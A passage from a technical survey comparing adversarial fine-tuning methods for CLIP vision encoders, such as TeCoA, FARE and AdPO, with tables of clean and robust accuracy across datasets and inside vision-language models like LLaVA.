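| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
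| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moves clean embeddings far from those of the original CLIP encoder, and an attack adds comparatively little to that distance. FARE's clean embeddings stay much closer to the originals. Raising FARE's training budget moves its clean embeddings further from the originals but brings the attacked ones nearer, the same trade-off as in the accuracy figures. FARE is trained to minimise this distance, so the comparison is bound to favour it. TeCoA's drift is harmful only where a later component relies on the original embeddings.

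### Why a FARE encoder fits into an existing VLM

LLaVA's developers trained its connector and language model on the original CLIP's output, so both depend on the lengths and directions of those vectors. A replacement encoder works without further training if its output is close enough to the original's, and FARE's loss encourages this. Schlarmann and colleagues say that retraining the connector could correct the changes in length that TeCoA causes, but they see no easy remedy for its distortion of concepts outside ImageNet.

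The formula only partly covers this use, so the evidence that FARE suits LLaVA is experimental. CLIP's vision encoder divides a picture into patches and produces one vector per patch, plus a summary vector called the class token. Zero-shot classification uses only the summary vector, and FARE's loss constrains only that vector. LLaVA also uses the patch vectors, and takes them from the second-to-last layer. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and compute but did not improve the results.

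LLaVA's caption score on unaltered COCO images was 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Testing without retraining LLaVA is the right comparison for a developer who wants a drop-in replacement, but it may understate what TeCoA could achieve with a new connector.

FARE takes its training targets from the original CLIP encoder and uses no labels that could correct a wrong embedding, so it reproduces CLIP's mistakes along with what CLIP gets right.

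### Giving up robustness on ImageNet

Schlarmann and colleagues chose FARE's training settings with a smaller CLIP encoder, using a training budget of 4/255. The setting that mattered was the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. They compared two values:

| | Original CLIP | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 62.2% | 51.7% | 51.1% |
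| ImageNet, robust at 2/255 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 29.6% |
| ImageNet, robust at 4/255 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 14.8% |
| 13 other datasets, clean | 64.1% | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| 13 other datasets, robust at 2/255 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| 13 other datasets, robust at 4/255 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 21.9% |

The higher learning rate gives about five points more robust accuracy on ImageNet. FARE uses the lower rate because it gives 4.2 points more clean accuracy on the other datasets. On those datasets, the lower rate hardly changes robust accuracy at 2/255 and reduces it by 1.9 points at 4/255. Much of the robustness gained from larger updates is therefore specific to ImageNet, even though FARE never uses ImageNet's labels. Changing the weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, made almost no difference.

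Schlarmann and colleagues report FARE's zero-shot accuracy on the same 13 datasets that guided their choice of learning rate. The encoder never trained on these datasets, and the advantage from choosing the learning rate this way is probably small because there were only two to choose from. A developer with a different application could reasonably choose the other rate.

### Guidance from a frozen CLIP model

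PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's labels and adds the original CLIP as a second source of supervision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, had noticed that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from their starting values than ordinary fine-tuning does. They responded with a loss that has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_0(z)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

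P(z) is the list of class probabilities that the current encoder gives for the attacked picture, and P₀(z) is the list from the frozen original encoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The middle term keeps the current encoder's predictions close to the original's. The last term penalises differences between the current encoder's predictions for the attacked and clean pictures, much as TRADES does.

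The original encoder receives the attacked image here, whereas in FARE it receives the clean one. An attack can fool the original encoder too, but at the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the middle term is zero and has no effect. Later attacks target the new encoder and probably become less effective against the original as the two sets of weights diverge.

Wang and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged the results over 16 datasets. TeCoA alone reached 47.0% clean and 27.0% robust accuracy. Adding the middle term, which uses the old model as a guide, raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%. Adding the last term, which makes predictions consistent, raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. The middle term therefore mainly restores clean accuracy, while the last term provides most of the extra robustness. An epoch with both terms takes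 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA alone.

They also tried matching embeddings instead of class probabilities in the middle term. With a squared-distance measure like FARE's, average clean accuracy fell to 38.3% and robust accuracy to 22.9%. This does not contradict FARE's results, because the target was the original model's embedding of an attacked picture, which may be wrong.

A different CLIP can also act as the guide. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that pictures altered to fool one CLIP architecture often fail to fool another, even if neither has had adversarial training. They use the second model, which they call a proxy, to teach the first. The procedure has two stages:

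- **Warm-up.** At a low learning rate, the target model learns to give attacked pictures the class probabilities that the proxy gives the clean versions. A running average of the weights preserves what the model knew earlier in training.
- **Transfer.** At a learning rate a thousand times higher, the target model learns to match the proxy's predictions on the attacked pictures themselves. At the start of each later epoch, the procedure averages the current weights equally with those from the warm-up.

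Averaging is meant to keep the model from adapting too closely to its training set, Tiny ImageNet. Adding the warm-up stage raised clean accuracy from 52.3% to 57.8% but lowered average robust accuracy from 38.1% to 35.2%. When the proxy teacher had itself been adversarially fine-tuned, the target model's robust accuracy was lower on nine of ten datasets.

These robust accuracies come from ten steps of PGD at 1/255. When Fu and colleagues used two attacks from AutoAttack instead, the method's average fell from 35.2% to 11.4%. They also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which uses gradients from both the proxy and the target. The target kept 42.5% accuracy, more than under plain PGD, so this attack is not a useful test of the worst case. An attacker also has no need to fool the proxy, because only the target model is used after training.

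The evaluation of PMG-AFT has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues reported 17.9% average robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but Fu and colleagues measured 5.6% with the same type of encoder, training set and budget. These methods may rank the same under a stronger attack, but their absolute robustness is much lower than the PGD figures.

### Attention and captions as supervision

Another way to retain general knowledge is to use more of the information in the text. TGA-ZSR adds a loss on attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that match the class text, to keep attacks from shifting them to the wrong region. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that TGA-ZSR was trained only on Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 small pictures, and that the same settings work less well on ImageNet.

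Class names leave out most of what a picture shows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with full captions in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method, DAFT, adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

$$L=\max\big(0,\;\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^+))+0.2\big)+0.5\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The correct caption is c⁺, and c⁻ is whichever other caption in the batch best matches the attacked picture. The caption term becomes zero once the correct caption leads by at least 0.2. When the researchers used the least similar caption as c⁻ instead, robust accuracy on classification datasets was only 0.2%, presumably because the correct caption already led by enough that the model had little left to learn.

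DAFT's ablation shows how much each part contributes. All its encoders were trained on COCO, and the figures are averages under attack at 2/255.

| Training signal | Classification accuracy | LLaVA caption score | LLaVA question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Original embedding only, as in FARE | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Both | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

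Most of the robustness comes from the FARE term. Adding captions improves robustness by one or two points but lowers average clean accuracy on the classification datasets from 58.3% to 57.4%. Replacing the captions with class labels while keeping guidance from the original encoder gave only 26.5% on classification, well below the FARE term alone. That result probably exaggerates the weakness of labels, because a COCO picture often shows several objects and no single class name describes it well.

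*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) continues the work on text guidance. It trains CLIP on the captioned web images of CC3M and still compares its method with TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and TGA-ZSR.

### Training through a language model

All these methods train the encoder based on its embeddings, whereas *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) trains it based on the answers that a VLM gives. *AdPO* adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for making language models favour one kind of answer over another. It attaches CLIP's encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters. Gradients pass through the whole system during training, but only the encoder's weights change.

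For each ImageNet picture x, PGD produces an altered version z whose embedding is far from the original, as in FARE. The small VLM then describes both pictures in response to a question such as "What is the content of the image?" Its answer for the clean picture, y⁺, becomes the preferred answer, and its answer for the attacked one, y⁻, becomes the rejected answer. No human labels are necessary. The loss is

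$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{0}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|z)}{\pi_{0}(y^-|z)}\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y^+|z)$$

where π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first part makes the good answer more likely for the clean picture and the bad answer less likely for the attacked one. Liu and colleagues found that this preserves clean performance but adds little robustness, since making one wrong answer less likely does not teach the model the right one. The last part does so directly, by raising the probability of the good answer when the model receives the attacked picture.

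The weight λ balances the two, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1. They contradict themselves on its effect, linking a larger λ to more robustness when they describe the method but to better clean performance when they discuss the experiments. The formula supports the first account, because λ multiplies the only term that rewards correct answers to attacked pictures.

In LLaVA, the AdPO encoder trained at 4/255 scored 109.2 on unaltered COCO pictures and 47.8 under attack at 4/255, compared with 102.4 and 40.9 for FARE. The gains on question answering were smaller. On questions about text in pictures, AdPO did better on unaltered inputs (30.0% against 27.6%) but slightly worse under attack (10.1% against 10.9%). This pattern fits the training task, which was to describe pictures. The attacked results come from only 500 pictures per dataset, so differences of about a point are not informative.

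AdPO also improved caption scores in OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model and connector from the small VLM used in training. On unaltered COCO images it scored 77.1, against 74.1 for FARE. What the encoder learned is therefore not specific to one language model.

### Learned prompts with frozen encoders

Prompt tuning uses the same training loop as fine-tuning, but updates a small set of additional inputs instead of CLIP's weights. A visual prompt can be a fixed pattern of pixel values added to every image, or extra vectors that enter the encoder alongside the image patches. Mao and colleagues found that visual prompts worked better than fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, but worse with TeCoA's text guidance.

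Wang and colleagues' tests of PMG-AFT support the second finding. Visual prompts trained with TeCoA's loss reached 18.3% average robust accuracy, barely above undefended CLIP's 17.4% under the same weak attack, and clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 28.5%. Prompts trained with PMG-AFT's loss reached 22.7% robust accuracy and 36.0% clean accuracy. With either loss, fine-tuning the encoder gave higher robust and clean accuracy than training a prompt. Prompt training reduced clean accuracy sharply even though a prompt has far fewer adjustable values than an encoder.

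Other methods replace the words around each class name in the text prompt with trained vectors. This can make zero-shot classification more robust, but it cannot protect a system like LLaVA, which uses CLIP's vision encoder without its text encoder.

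## What adversarial fine-tuning loses on datasets it was not trained on

After adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, a CLIP encoder can keep its accuracy on ImageNet's test images but lose tens of percentage points on other datasets. The robustness it gains carries over to many everyday objects but hardly at all to aircraft, car models or satellite images. Several experiments suggest that the narrow training data causes much of the damage, though their estimates of how much vary.

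### Clean accuracy beyond ImageNet

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested TeCoA and FARE encoders on five datasets that share classes with ImageNet but contain different pictures:

- ImageNet-V2 has newer photographs, collected in the same way as ImageNet's own test set.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
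- ObjectNet has household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places.
- ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs that an earlier ImageNet classifier got wrong.

They also measured caption retrieval on COCO, where the encoder must find a picture's caption among all the captions in the test set. The budgets in the table are those used in training, and all figures are percentages measured on unaltered pictures.

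| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 32.5 | 40.6 | 19.8 | 23.7 |
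| COCO caption retrieval | 56.4 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 32.9 | 45.9 |

TeCoA trained at 2/255 gains 4.6 points on ImageNet and loses 38.3 on ImageNet-A. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would see no loss.

Accuracy rises on ImageNet, the training dataset, but falls elsewhere, which points to overfitting. If adversarial training only made the encoder less precise, accuracy should fall on ImageNet too. The encoder must have learned something useful about ImageNet while losing some of what CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Memorised training pictures can't explain the gain, because the ImageNet scores come from test pictures. The encoder adapted to ImageNet's kind of photograph and its list of classes, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points even on the closely matched ImageNet-V2. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits severely because ImageNet lacks diversity.

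This argument is weaker for FARE, which uses no labels and gains nothing on ImageNet. Training at 2/255 lowers its accuracy by 1.0 point there and by 30.2 points on ImageNet-A. Some of that difference may arise because ImageNet-A's pictures are harder. On a hard picture the correct class often leads by very little, so a small loss of precision in the encoder causes many more errors on hard pictures than on easy ones. The sketches support this explanation, because FARE trained at 2/255 loses no accuracy on them even though they look much less like ImageNet photographs than ImageNet-A's pictures do.

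Before adversarial fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A is also unusually high. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on different web data, reaches 72.8% on ImageNet but only 46.5% on ImageNet-A. Some of CLIP's drop in accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore be the loss of an advantage that came from OpenAI's private training data.

### How far robustness transfers

The same tests included attacks at 4/255, using two versions of Auto-PGD with 100 steps each on 1,000 pictures per dataset. Under these attacks, TeCoA trained at 4/255 has 42.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 3.0% on ImageNet-A. Lower clean accuracy on ImageNet-A explains part of the gap, since pictures that the encoder misclassifies before the attack already count as errors. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this.

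| Test set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Share kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 54.2% | 34.3% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 57% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 41.9% | 56% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.1% | 30.6% | 48% |
| ObjectNet | 39.6% | 13.1% | 33% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.8% | 3.0% | 15% |

Robustness learned on photographs transfers well to drawings and paintings, but poorly to photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, and worst to pictures that classifiers already found confusing. Transfer seems to depend less on visual style than on how clearly a picture shows its class.

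Outside ImageNet, TeCoA keeps its full robustness advantage over FARE only on ImageNet-V2, which closely matches ImageNet. With both encoders trained at 4/255, TeCoA leads by 7.1 points on ImageNet and 7.3 on ImageNet-V2, but by 3.4 on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, 1.2 on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on ImageNet-A.

### Results by type of image

Most papers on zero-shot robustness use a similar suite of about 15 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues tested 13 datasets besides ImageNet, and their results differ so much between datasets that an average alone can be misleading. The attack in this table uses a perturbation budget of 4/255, the same budget used to train both hardened encoders.

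| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyday objects** | | | | | |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 37.1% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 21.5% | 20.2% |
| **Fine-grained classes** | | | | | |
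| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Aircraft models | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| **Other image types** | | | | | |
| Textures (DTD) | 55.2% | 38.0% | 43.8% | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| Pathology slides (PCAM) | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.2% |
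| **Average of all 13** | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

On datasets of everyday objects, adversarial fine-tuning loses the least accuracy when the images are ordinary photographs, as in STL-10 and Caltech-101. The losses are larger on the CIFAR datasets, which may be because their tiny images blur when enlarged to CLIP's input size.

Fine-grained classes are harder to protect because their prompts are so similar. For an image z and two prompts a and b, the lead of one class over the other has an upper limit:

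$$\big|\cos(\phi(z),\psi(a))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(b))\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2-2\cos(\psi(a),\psi(b))}$$

If two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.75, an image's similarity to one can exceed its similarity to the other by at most 0.71. If the prompts have a similarity of 0.95, the limit is 0.32. Actual differences are much smaller than either limit, but the more alike two prompts are, the less an embedding has to move before the answer changes.

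Pet breeds are an exception among the fine-grained datasets. TeCoA keeps 73% of its clean accuracy on them under attack, compared with 22% on car models. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds but very few for flowers or aircraft, so fine-tuning on it trains the encoder to tell dogs apart. This fits the overfitting explanation, because robustness is highest where the test classes resemble the training classes.

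Clean accuracy falls most on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. FARE reduces it from 62.6% to 18.3%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the fine-tuned encoder is of little use for these images even without an attacker. Its robust accuracy, 11.1%, is close to chance.

PCAM tests whether a model can tell if a small piece of tissue contains a tumour. CLIP's 52.0% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the dataset can't show how much accuracy the defence loses. It can still distort the average, because a model that gives nearly every image the same answer is right about half the time, with or without an attack. FARE's 50.0% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy are consistent with this. Without PCAM, the average robust accuracies of FARE and TeCoA at 4/255 are 31.0% and 30.9%, so almost all of FARE's lead comes from PCAM, where neither encoder works.

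CLIP models built for medicine give a better test. In *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, Dong, Liu and colleagues applied adversarial fine-tuning to a radiology version of CLIP and tested it on three collections of chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a disease above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On ChestX-ray14, FARE scored 0.687 on clean images and 0.533 under a 20-step PGD attack at 1/255, the smallest budget in common use. Their own method, MOO-AD, scored 0.724 and 0.561, so even the best of these defences was close to guessing under attack on that collection. On CheXpert, MOO-AD fell from 0.883 to 0.715 under attack. Dong and colleagues give no results for the undefended radiology model, so the effect of fine-tuning on clean AUC is unknown.

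### Narrow data or adversarial training?

Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet pictures can also lower CLIP's accuracy on other datasets, so comparing it with adversarial fine-tuning shows how much of the loss comes from the attacks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with a small CLIP encoder and a perturbation budget of 1/255, varying the number of ImageNet pictures per class. The table gives averages over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The attack alters the picture and replaces a word in the prompt, so the robust accuracies are lower than under an attack on the picture alone.

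| Training pictures per class | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 63.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 65.3% | 62.7% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 54.8% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 59.0% | 51.7% | 15.0% |
| All | 54.2% | 54.3% | 20.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on all of ImageNet loses as much clean accuracy as TeCoA does. It loses more on aircraft, where accuracy falls from 20.0% to 5.6%, compared with 13.9% for TeCoA, and on satellite images, where it falls from 38.5% to 18.0%, compared with 26.4% for TeCoA. Fine-tuning can therefore cause this kind of damage on unfamiliar images even without adversarial examples.

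With only five training pictures per class, however, ordinary fine-tuning slightly improves on the original CLIP, while TeCoA already loses more than eight points. Adversarial training itself appears to cause a loss even with little data, and ordinary fine-tuning comes to lose a similar amount as it adapts to more ImageNet data. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary fine-tuning changed both of CLIP's encoders and TeCoA changed only the vision encoder.

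In a second comparison, the data accounts for less of the loss. In their work on proxy robustness, Fu and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet and averaged clean accuracy over 16 datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from 59.9% to 54.8%, and TeCoA lowered it to 47.0%. By that measure, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 40% of TeCoA's loss.

Zhou and colleagues also trained and tested on the same dataset, which removes most of the shift between training and test data. On CIFAR-100, TeCoA then raised the original CLIP's clean accuracy from 62.3% to 80.0% and its robust accuracy from 4.6% to 60.7%. They conclude that robust and clean accuracy can rise together when training and test data match. But ordinary fine-tuning reached a higher clean accuracy than TeCoA, with 85.2% on CIFAR-100 and 79.0% against 66.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore still lowers clean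 accuracy on familiar data compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the gain from training on the right dataset is larger than this loss.

If narrow data is the problem, more varied data should help. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ImageNet with one million random image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They kept the number close to ImageNet's 1.28 million so that a larger dataset could not explain any improvement. Their method, AdvFLYP, computes perturbations for a whole batch at once to disrupt the model's matching of pictures with captions, then trains the vision encoder to match them correctly. It outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets, and adding more web pairs steadily improved the results.

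AdvFLYP changes the training loss as well as the data, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone. Xing and colleagues argue that both matter. An ImageNet loss pulls every picture of a dog towards the same short prompt, while a web caption describes one picture. Captions alone seem to contribute little. Wang and colleagues found that DAFT's small gain in robust accuracy over FARE was hardly larger at 4/255, where it was 1.4 points.

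### Clean losses inside large VLMs

The encoder's losses carry over to a large VLM that uses it, but the effect depends on the task. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered inputs, using encoders trained at the budgets listed.

| Task | Original CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 20.7% |
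| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 66.9% | 63.2% |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 64.5% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| Object presence (POPE, F1 score) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Captions (Flickr30k, CIDEr) | 77.5 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 48.6 |

The figures come from Schlarmann and colleagues, and the DiffCAP paper by Fu and colleagues gives the same figures for TextVQA, VQAv2 and Flickr30k. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran their own TextVQA test and got similar results: 37.0% with the original encoder, 26.2% with FARE and 19.5% with TeCoA (both trained at 4/255).

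The largest losses are on reading text in images. LLaVA loses about a quarter of its accuracy on TextVQA with FARE trained at 4/255, and 44% with TeCoA. Recognising letters depends on fine strokes, and an encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes may discard some of that detail. On ScienceQA the losses are only 3% and 7%, probably because the language model can answer many of the multiple-choice questions from their text and its own knowledge. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude from the small loss that FARE does not harm reasoning, but a test that relies less on the image is also less able to detect a damaged encoder.

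POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects it finds. TeCoA lowers LLaVA's score from 84.5 to 72.2, which means the model more often reports objects that are absent or misses objects that are there. Because "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, a model that always says "yes" scores 66.7. The drop therefore removes about two thirds of LLaVA's advantage over a model that ignores the picture.

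The losses are similar in OpenFlamingo, though its scores start lower. Its TextVQA accuracy falls from 23.8% to 18.6% with FARE and 15.4% with TeCoA, and its VQAv2 accuracy falls from 48.5% to 46.1% with FARE and 44.8% with TeCoA.

VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, is the one benchmark that does not fit the pattern. Wang and colleagues measured 54.1% for the undefended LLaVA, 55.4% with FARE and 55.7% with TeCoA. Many of the photographs lack the information needed for an answer, and the correct response is then that the question is unanswerable. An encoder that recognises less may lead the model to give that response more often.

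### Whether newer methods have narrowed the gap

Newer methods have clearly reduced the loss of clean accuracy at perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. There is much less evidence that they do so at 4/255, where robust accuracy on unfamiliar datasets remains low.

In the most informative recent comparison, Dong and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet with several methods at a perturbation budget of 2/255, then tested them with AutoAttack at three budgets. All the encoders have the same small architecture, and the averages cover ImageNet and 14 other datasets.

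| Method | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 3/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 49.7% | 27.0% | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| FARE | 56.7% | 29.3% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| MOO-AD | 59.0% | 34.2% | 24.3% | 16.6% |

The loss in clean accuracy falls from 16.1 points with TeCoA to 8.2 with FARE and 5.9 with MOO-AD. MOO-AD trains a small CLIP encoder to match the predictions of a larger, adversarially trained one. It also generates ten altered versions of each training image and pushes them towards different wrong classes.

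Dong and colleagues' comparison of attack types adds to the evidence for overfitting. Training on untargeted attacks, which can cause any wrong classification, gave 28.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 16.2% on scenes, flowers and CIFAR-100. Training on targeted attacks gave 25.3% and 19.6%. The standard untargeted attack therefore makes robustness more specific to the training set. MOO-AD's mixture reached 35.7% and 24.1%, but took nearly 99 minutes per epoch, compared with 55 minutes when it generated one altered version per picture.

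MOO-AD's lead over FARE is smaller on datasets that properly test zero-shot recognition. Under 20 steps of PGD at 2/255, its average accuracy is 4.8 points higher, but that average includes ImageNet, which both methods trained on, and PCAM, where MOO-AD leads by 21.9 points even though its clean accuracy is 49.8%, no better than guessing. On the other 13 datasets, the lead is 2.9 points. MOO-AD hardly improves results on satellite images, and on clean EuroSAT images it scores 22.1%, against 38.3% for the original encoder.

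Many other papers report their main results only at a budget of 1/255, where defences lose less accuracy. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), average clean accuracy on 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning is 62.5% for CLIP, 58.3% for FARE, 55.0% for PMG-AFT and 53.6% for TeCoA. FARE is slightly more accurate than the original CLIP encoder on flowers and cars. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports robust accuracy 6.4 points above FARE's at the same budget, averaged over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. It also reports gains over earlier methods with a larger training budget.

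The proxy method of Fu and colleagues has one of the smallest losses of clean accuracy, 2.1 points on average. The loss varies widely between datasets, and on flowers accuracy falls from 65.7% to 50.1%. When trained and tested with perturbations of up to 4/255, the method reaches 56.0% clean and 17.8% robust accuracy. The robust figure was measured with ten-step PGD and is probably much too high, because at 1/255 the method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only about a third of its accuracy under PGD. Averages from different papers are also hard to compare. For example, Fu and colleagues measure 19.4% for undefended CLIP on Caltech-101, while other teams measure 83% to 87%.

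*TIMA*, by Ma, Cheng and colleagues, adjusts both of CLIP's encoders and requires the correct class to score higher than the others by a margin that depends on how similar the class names are. After training on Tiny ImageNet with perturbations of only 1/255, it averages 21.7% robust accuracy against perturbations of 8/255, compared with 8.4% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy averages 59.3%, compared with 53.8% for TeCoA and 67.8% for the original CLIP.

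The attack in that test seems too weak to support the 8/255 figure. Undefended CLIP's accuracy on food pictures rises from 4.0% at 1/255 to 10.1% at 8/255. An attack that finds the worst case could not produce this rise, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Even against this attack, robustness at 8/255 is concentrated in everyday objects. TIMA keeps 73.8% accuracy on STL-10, but only 3.3% on flowers, 2.3% on textures, 1.2% on cars and none on aircraft.

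## Adversarial training at larger scale: data, compute and the whole model

If ImageNet is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to run adversarial training on web-scale data like that used to train CLIP. Two projects with overlapping teams did this in 2024 and 2025. Their encoders are far more robust than fine-tuned ones and lose less clean accuracy on most datasets, but they still lose some. The adversarially pretrained CLIP scores 7 points lower on ImageNet and 37 points lower on ImageNet-A than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same dataset. Its training took about 3.5 times the compute of ordinary training on the same schedule, and several hundred times that of fine-tuning.

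### How AdvXL reached a billion images

Generated images greatly improved robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, but *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from earlier attempts on large datasets such as ImageNet as limited. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024)used real images from the web instead. Its method, AdvXL, trains on collections as large as DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images filtered from 12.8 billion candidates. AdvXL also raised the size of the largest adversarially trained networks from about 200 million parameters to a billion.

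Web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL gets its training targets from a frozen text encoder taken from an earlier, ordinary CLIP run. The loss is TeCoA's with captions in place of class names. An image's own caption is the right answer and the other captions in the batch are wrong answers, which change with every batch, so there is no fixed list of classes to overfit. A second term matches captions to images in the same way. The text encoder's size hardly affected robust accuracy, which was 62.2% or 62.3% with each of three sizes.

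AdvXL saves compute by doing most of its training on small images with a weak attack, then finishing briefly on larger images with a stronger attack. Wang, Li and colleagues tested each part of this schedule on ImageNet with a small network, measuring robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD. Training on full-size images throughout gave 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy. Shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels a side in the long first stage cut that stage's compute to a quarter and gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of each full-size image instead saved as much compute but gave only 67.3% and 46.5%, probably because a shrunken image keeps more of the content than the visible quarter of a full-size one.

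Cutting the first stage from three PGD steps to one halved the compute again without changing robust accuracy. Removing the final stage, however, lowered robust accuracy from 52.5% to 39.3%.

These savings made it possible to vary the network and the data separately. In the table, ViT-L (about 300 million parameters) and ViT-H (about 630 million) are vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP's larger encoders use. Compute is relative to the first row. The last stage of training for every model was adversarial training on ImageNet.

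| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 1.0 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
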